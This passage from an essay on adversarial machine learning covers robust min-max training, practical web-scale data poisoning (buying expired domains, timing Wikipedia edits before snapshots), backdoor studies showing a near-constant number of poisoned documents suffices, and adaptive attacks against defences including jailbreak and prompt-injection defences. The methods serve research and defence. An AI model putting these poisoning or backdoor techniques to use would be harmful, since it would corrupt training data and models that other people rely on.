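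Under attack, the network classified every CIFAR-10 training image correctly but fewer than half of the test images, so solving the min-max problem on the training data was not the main obstacle. The exact solution for a robust SVM also covers only its training data, but a linear classifier is much less able to memorise that data.

When the permitted changes were large, training a network against the one-step attack did not protect it from PGD, because the network adapted only to the few kinds of altered image that the one-step attack produces. Vaccinating PDFrate had failed in the same way.

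Mądry and colleagues trace their formula to Abraham Wald's work on statistical decisions from 1939 onwards and to the later field of robust optimisation. They credit three papers from 2015 with first stating it explicitly for adversarial examples. Neither version of their paper cites Globerson and Roweis, Teo and colleagues or Xu and colleagues, who had published min-max training for SVMs between 2006 and 2009. The conference version adds Dalvi and colleagues to its examples of attacks. Both versions cite a 2016 thesis by Torkamani on robust large-margin classifiers, but only in a list of recent work on deep networks. The SVM and neural network papers share a method from robust optimisation, but the neural network researchers seem to have reached it without drawing on the SVM work.

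### Poisoning data from the web

Papernot and colleagues wrote in 2016 that poisoning was still largely unexplored, and mentioned only work on SVMs and anomaly detectors. Interest grew as developers began to train on billions of images and pages from the web, too many to check by hand. Biggio and Roli had by then pointed to a case outside the laboratory, Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which learned from its conversations on Twitter. Microsoft shut it down after 16 hours because it had begun to post racist comments. They also mention an accusation, which Kaspersky denied, that the antivirus company had poisoned competitors' products by submitting misleading files to a shared scanning service.

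Most poisoning studies assume that the attacker can get examples into the training data. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways to do it.

Many image collections are only lists of web addresses and captions, and each user downloads the images separately. Some of the addresses are on domains whose owners have stopped paying for them. An attacker can buy such a domain and serve a different image to everyone who downloads the collection later. Carlini and colleagues calculated that an attacker could have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its 400 million images, for $60. For $1,000, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.02% of any of the ten collections they studied. Existing attacks on such data often require control of only 0.01% of it.

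The second method exploits the periodic snapshots of Wikipedia that developers train on. The snapshot program visits articles in a predictable order, so an attacker can estimate when it will reach an article and change the text just before. Editors usually undo vandalism within minutes, but the snapshot keeps the altered version.

In the first attack, the attacker controls the image but not its caption. Similarly, the attacker against SpamBayes wrote the messages, but the victim chose the labels. The first attack is therefore more realistic than the 2012 attack on SVMs, in which the attacker also chose the label. Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack that had poisoned a web-scale data set.

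Both weaknesses have simple remedies. The publisher of an image collection can include a cryptographic fingerprint of each image so that users can detect a replacement, although the check also rejects images that someone has merely resized. Six of the ten collections adopted fingerprints. Wikipedia could randomise the order of its snapshots or hold back recent edits until moderators have had time to check them. These measures prevent an attacker from replacing content that was harmless when the publisher collected it, but not from publishing poisoned pages before the collection begins.

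### A fixed number of documents

Researchers had usually measured poisoned data as a share of the training data. A larger model trains on more text, so an attacker who needs a fixed share has to write more. At 0.1%, the share used in one earlier study of language models, poisoning a training set of 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words) would take 260 million tokens, which would be impractical for most people.

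Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether the attacker needs to control a fixed share of the training data. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They planted a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Each poisoned document consisted of up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger, then 400 to 900 random tokens. A successfully poisoned model writes gibberish after the trigger and behaves normally otherwise.

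Researchers trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, adding 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though those 250 made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest models and 0.00016% for the largest. The largest models had seen more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not weaken the attack.

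A second experiment continued training an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Success again depended mostly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, not on their share of the data. The same was true for a model fine-tuned to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. This backdoor is closer to what a real attacker might want, but it requires access to the fine-tuning data, which is harder to get than publishing text on the public web.

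These results are compatible with Kearns and Li's finding that the damage an attacker can force depends on the share of malicious examples, because Kearns and Li measured errors on ordinary inputs. A backdoor affects only inputs with the trigger. Clean text almost never contains the trigger, so more clean text gives the model little evidence against the backdoor.

The SpamBayes formula shows how a fixed number of attack messages can remain effective as the training set grows, even in a much simpler learner. Suppose a word never occurs in a user's mail until ten attack messages contain it. If the default score is 0.5 and carries the weight of one message, the word's score becomes (0.5 + 10)/(1 + 10), or about 0.95. The score is the same whether the user has a thousand other messages or a million. By contrast, an attacker trying to move the centroid of an anomaly detector needs twice as many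 points when there is twice as much data, because the centroid averages in every clean point.

An attacker can therefore plant a backdoor even when only a small percentage of the training data is poisoned. As training sets grow, an attacker who needs only a few hundred documents has more places to put them. However, the experiments only covered models of up to 13 billion parameters, so they do not establish that the number of documents needed stays constant for much larger models. That number may also depend on the behaviour the attacker wants. In the language-switching experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. The rate varied with how the poison had been mixed into the data, but Souly and colleagues did not find a clear pattern.

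### Testing a defence against an informed attacker

Later evaluations of defences also repeated an early mistake, which was to test a defence with an attack unsuited to it. Biggio and Roli describe a detector for malicious PDFs that Šrndić and Laskov proposed in 2013, which used an SVM with an RBF kernel. The most aggressive attack Šrndić and Laskov could devise evaded it with only 0.025% of malicious files, and they suggested that the kernel's transformation was too complicated for an attacker to reverse. But their attack was suited to linear classifiers. Biggio and colleagues demonstrated later that year that an attacker can use the gradient to find which features to change, without reversing the transformation.

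Biggio and Roli concluded that designers should test every classifier against the worst attack allowed under the same assumptions about the attacker. They also criticised testing only for the smallest change that fools a classifier. Such tests measure how sensitive the classifier is, but a real attacker will change the input as much as the situation permits.

Several defences for neural networks failed because their designers had tested them only against weak attacks. Defensive distillation, which trains a network in a way that hides useful gradients, withstood simple gradient attacks, but attackers could get around it by preparing their inputs on a surrogate model with a smoother score. The neural network in the 2013 PDF experiments had seemed robust for a similar reason, since its score was almost flat far from the boundary. By 2018, according to Mądry and colleagues, stronger attacks adapted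 to the defence had bypassed most of the proposed methods.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found that adaptive attacks also defeated many published defences for language models. The defences were meant to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts that make a model ignore its safety training, or prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in text that the model reads.

### Who discovered adversarial examples

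Biggio and Roli date the field to 2004 rather than 2014, and mention that Matsumoto and colleagues had fooled fingerprint readers with artificial fingers even earlier. A workshop on machine learning in adversarial environments took place in 2007, and an annual one on AI and security was in its tenth year by 2017. Biggio and Roli write that deep learning researchers had been "re-discovering well-known phenomena", including surrogate models and iterative gradient attacks. They describe the work of Szegedy and colleagues and their own 2013 attack as parallel discoveries that began from different questions.

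Others still give the credit to Szegedy and colleagues. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), for example, states that they were the first to observe the phenomenon. It defines an adversarial example as the result of a small change to a natural input, and focuses mainly on changes that people can't see. By that definition the claim is reasonable, since people can see the padding in a spam message, and the 3 that Biggio and colleagues turned into a 7 ended up looking like a mixture of the two. Nobody had expected networks that recognised objects so accurately to fail on pictures that looked unchanged to a person, and no spammer or other adversary was involved.

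Spam researchers had studied adversarial examples for almost ten years by 2013, if the term covers any input that someone alters to mislead a classifier. The citations support Biggio and Roli's complaint that later researchers overlooked earlier methods as well as examples. Min-max training, for instance, does not depend on whether a person can see the change.

The emphasis on invisible changes also raised doubts about whether the newer research was studying security at all. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Gilmer and colleagues argued that researchers who study a set of attacker rules in a security context should give at least one convincing example of a situation where those rules apply, preferably one based on an existing system with a plausibly motivated attacker.

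Spam meets this requirement easily, but it is harder to find an attacker who can alter every pixel of an image and must keep each change below 8 of 255 steps. Someone trying to get a forbidden picture past a filter, for example, could crop it, add a border or choose another picture, and would not care whether a viewer noticed. A defence that works only against changes below that limit may do little to stop such a person.

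The objection applies to claims about security, but Mądry and colleagues had a second reason for studying small changes. They took the failures as evidence that networks do not learn the underlying concepts robustly, which would be worth knowing even if nobody attacked a network.
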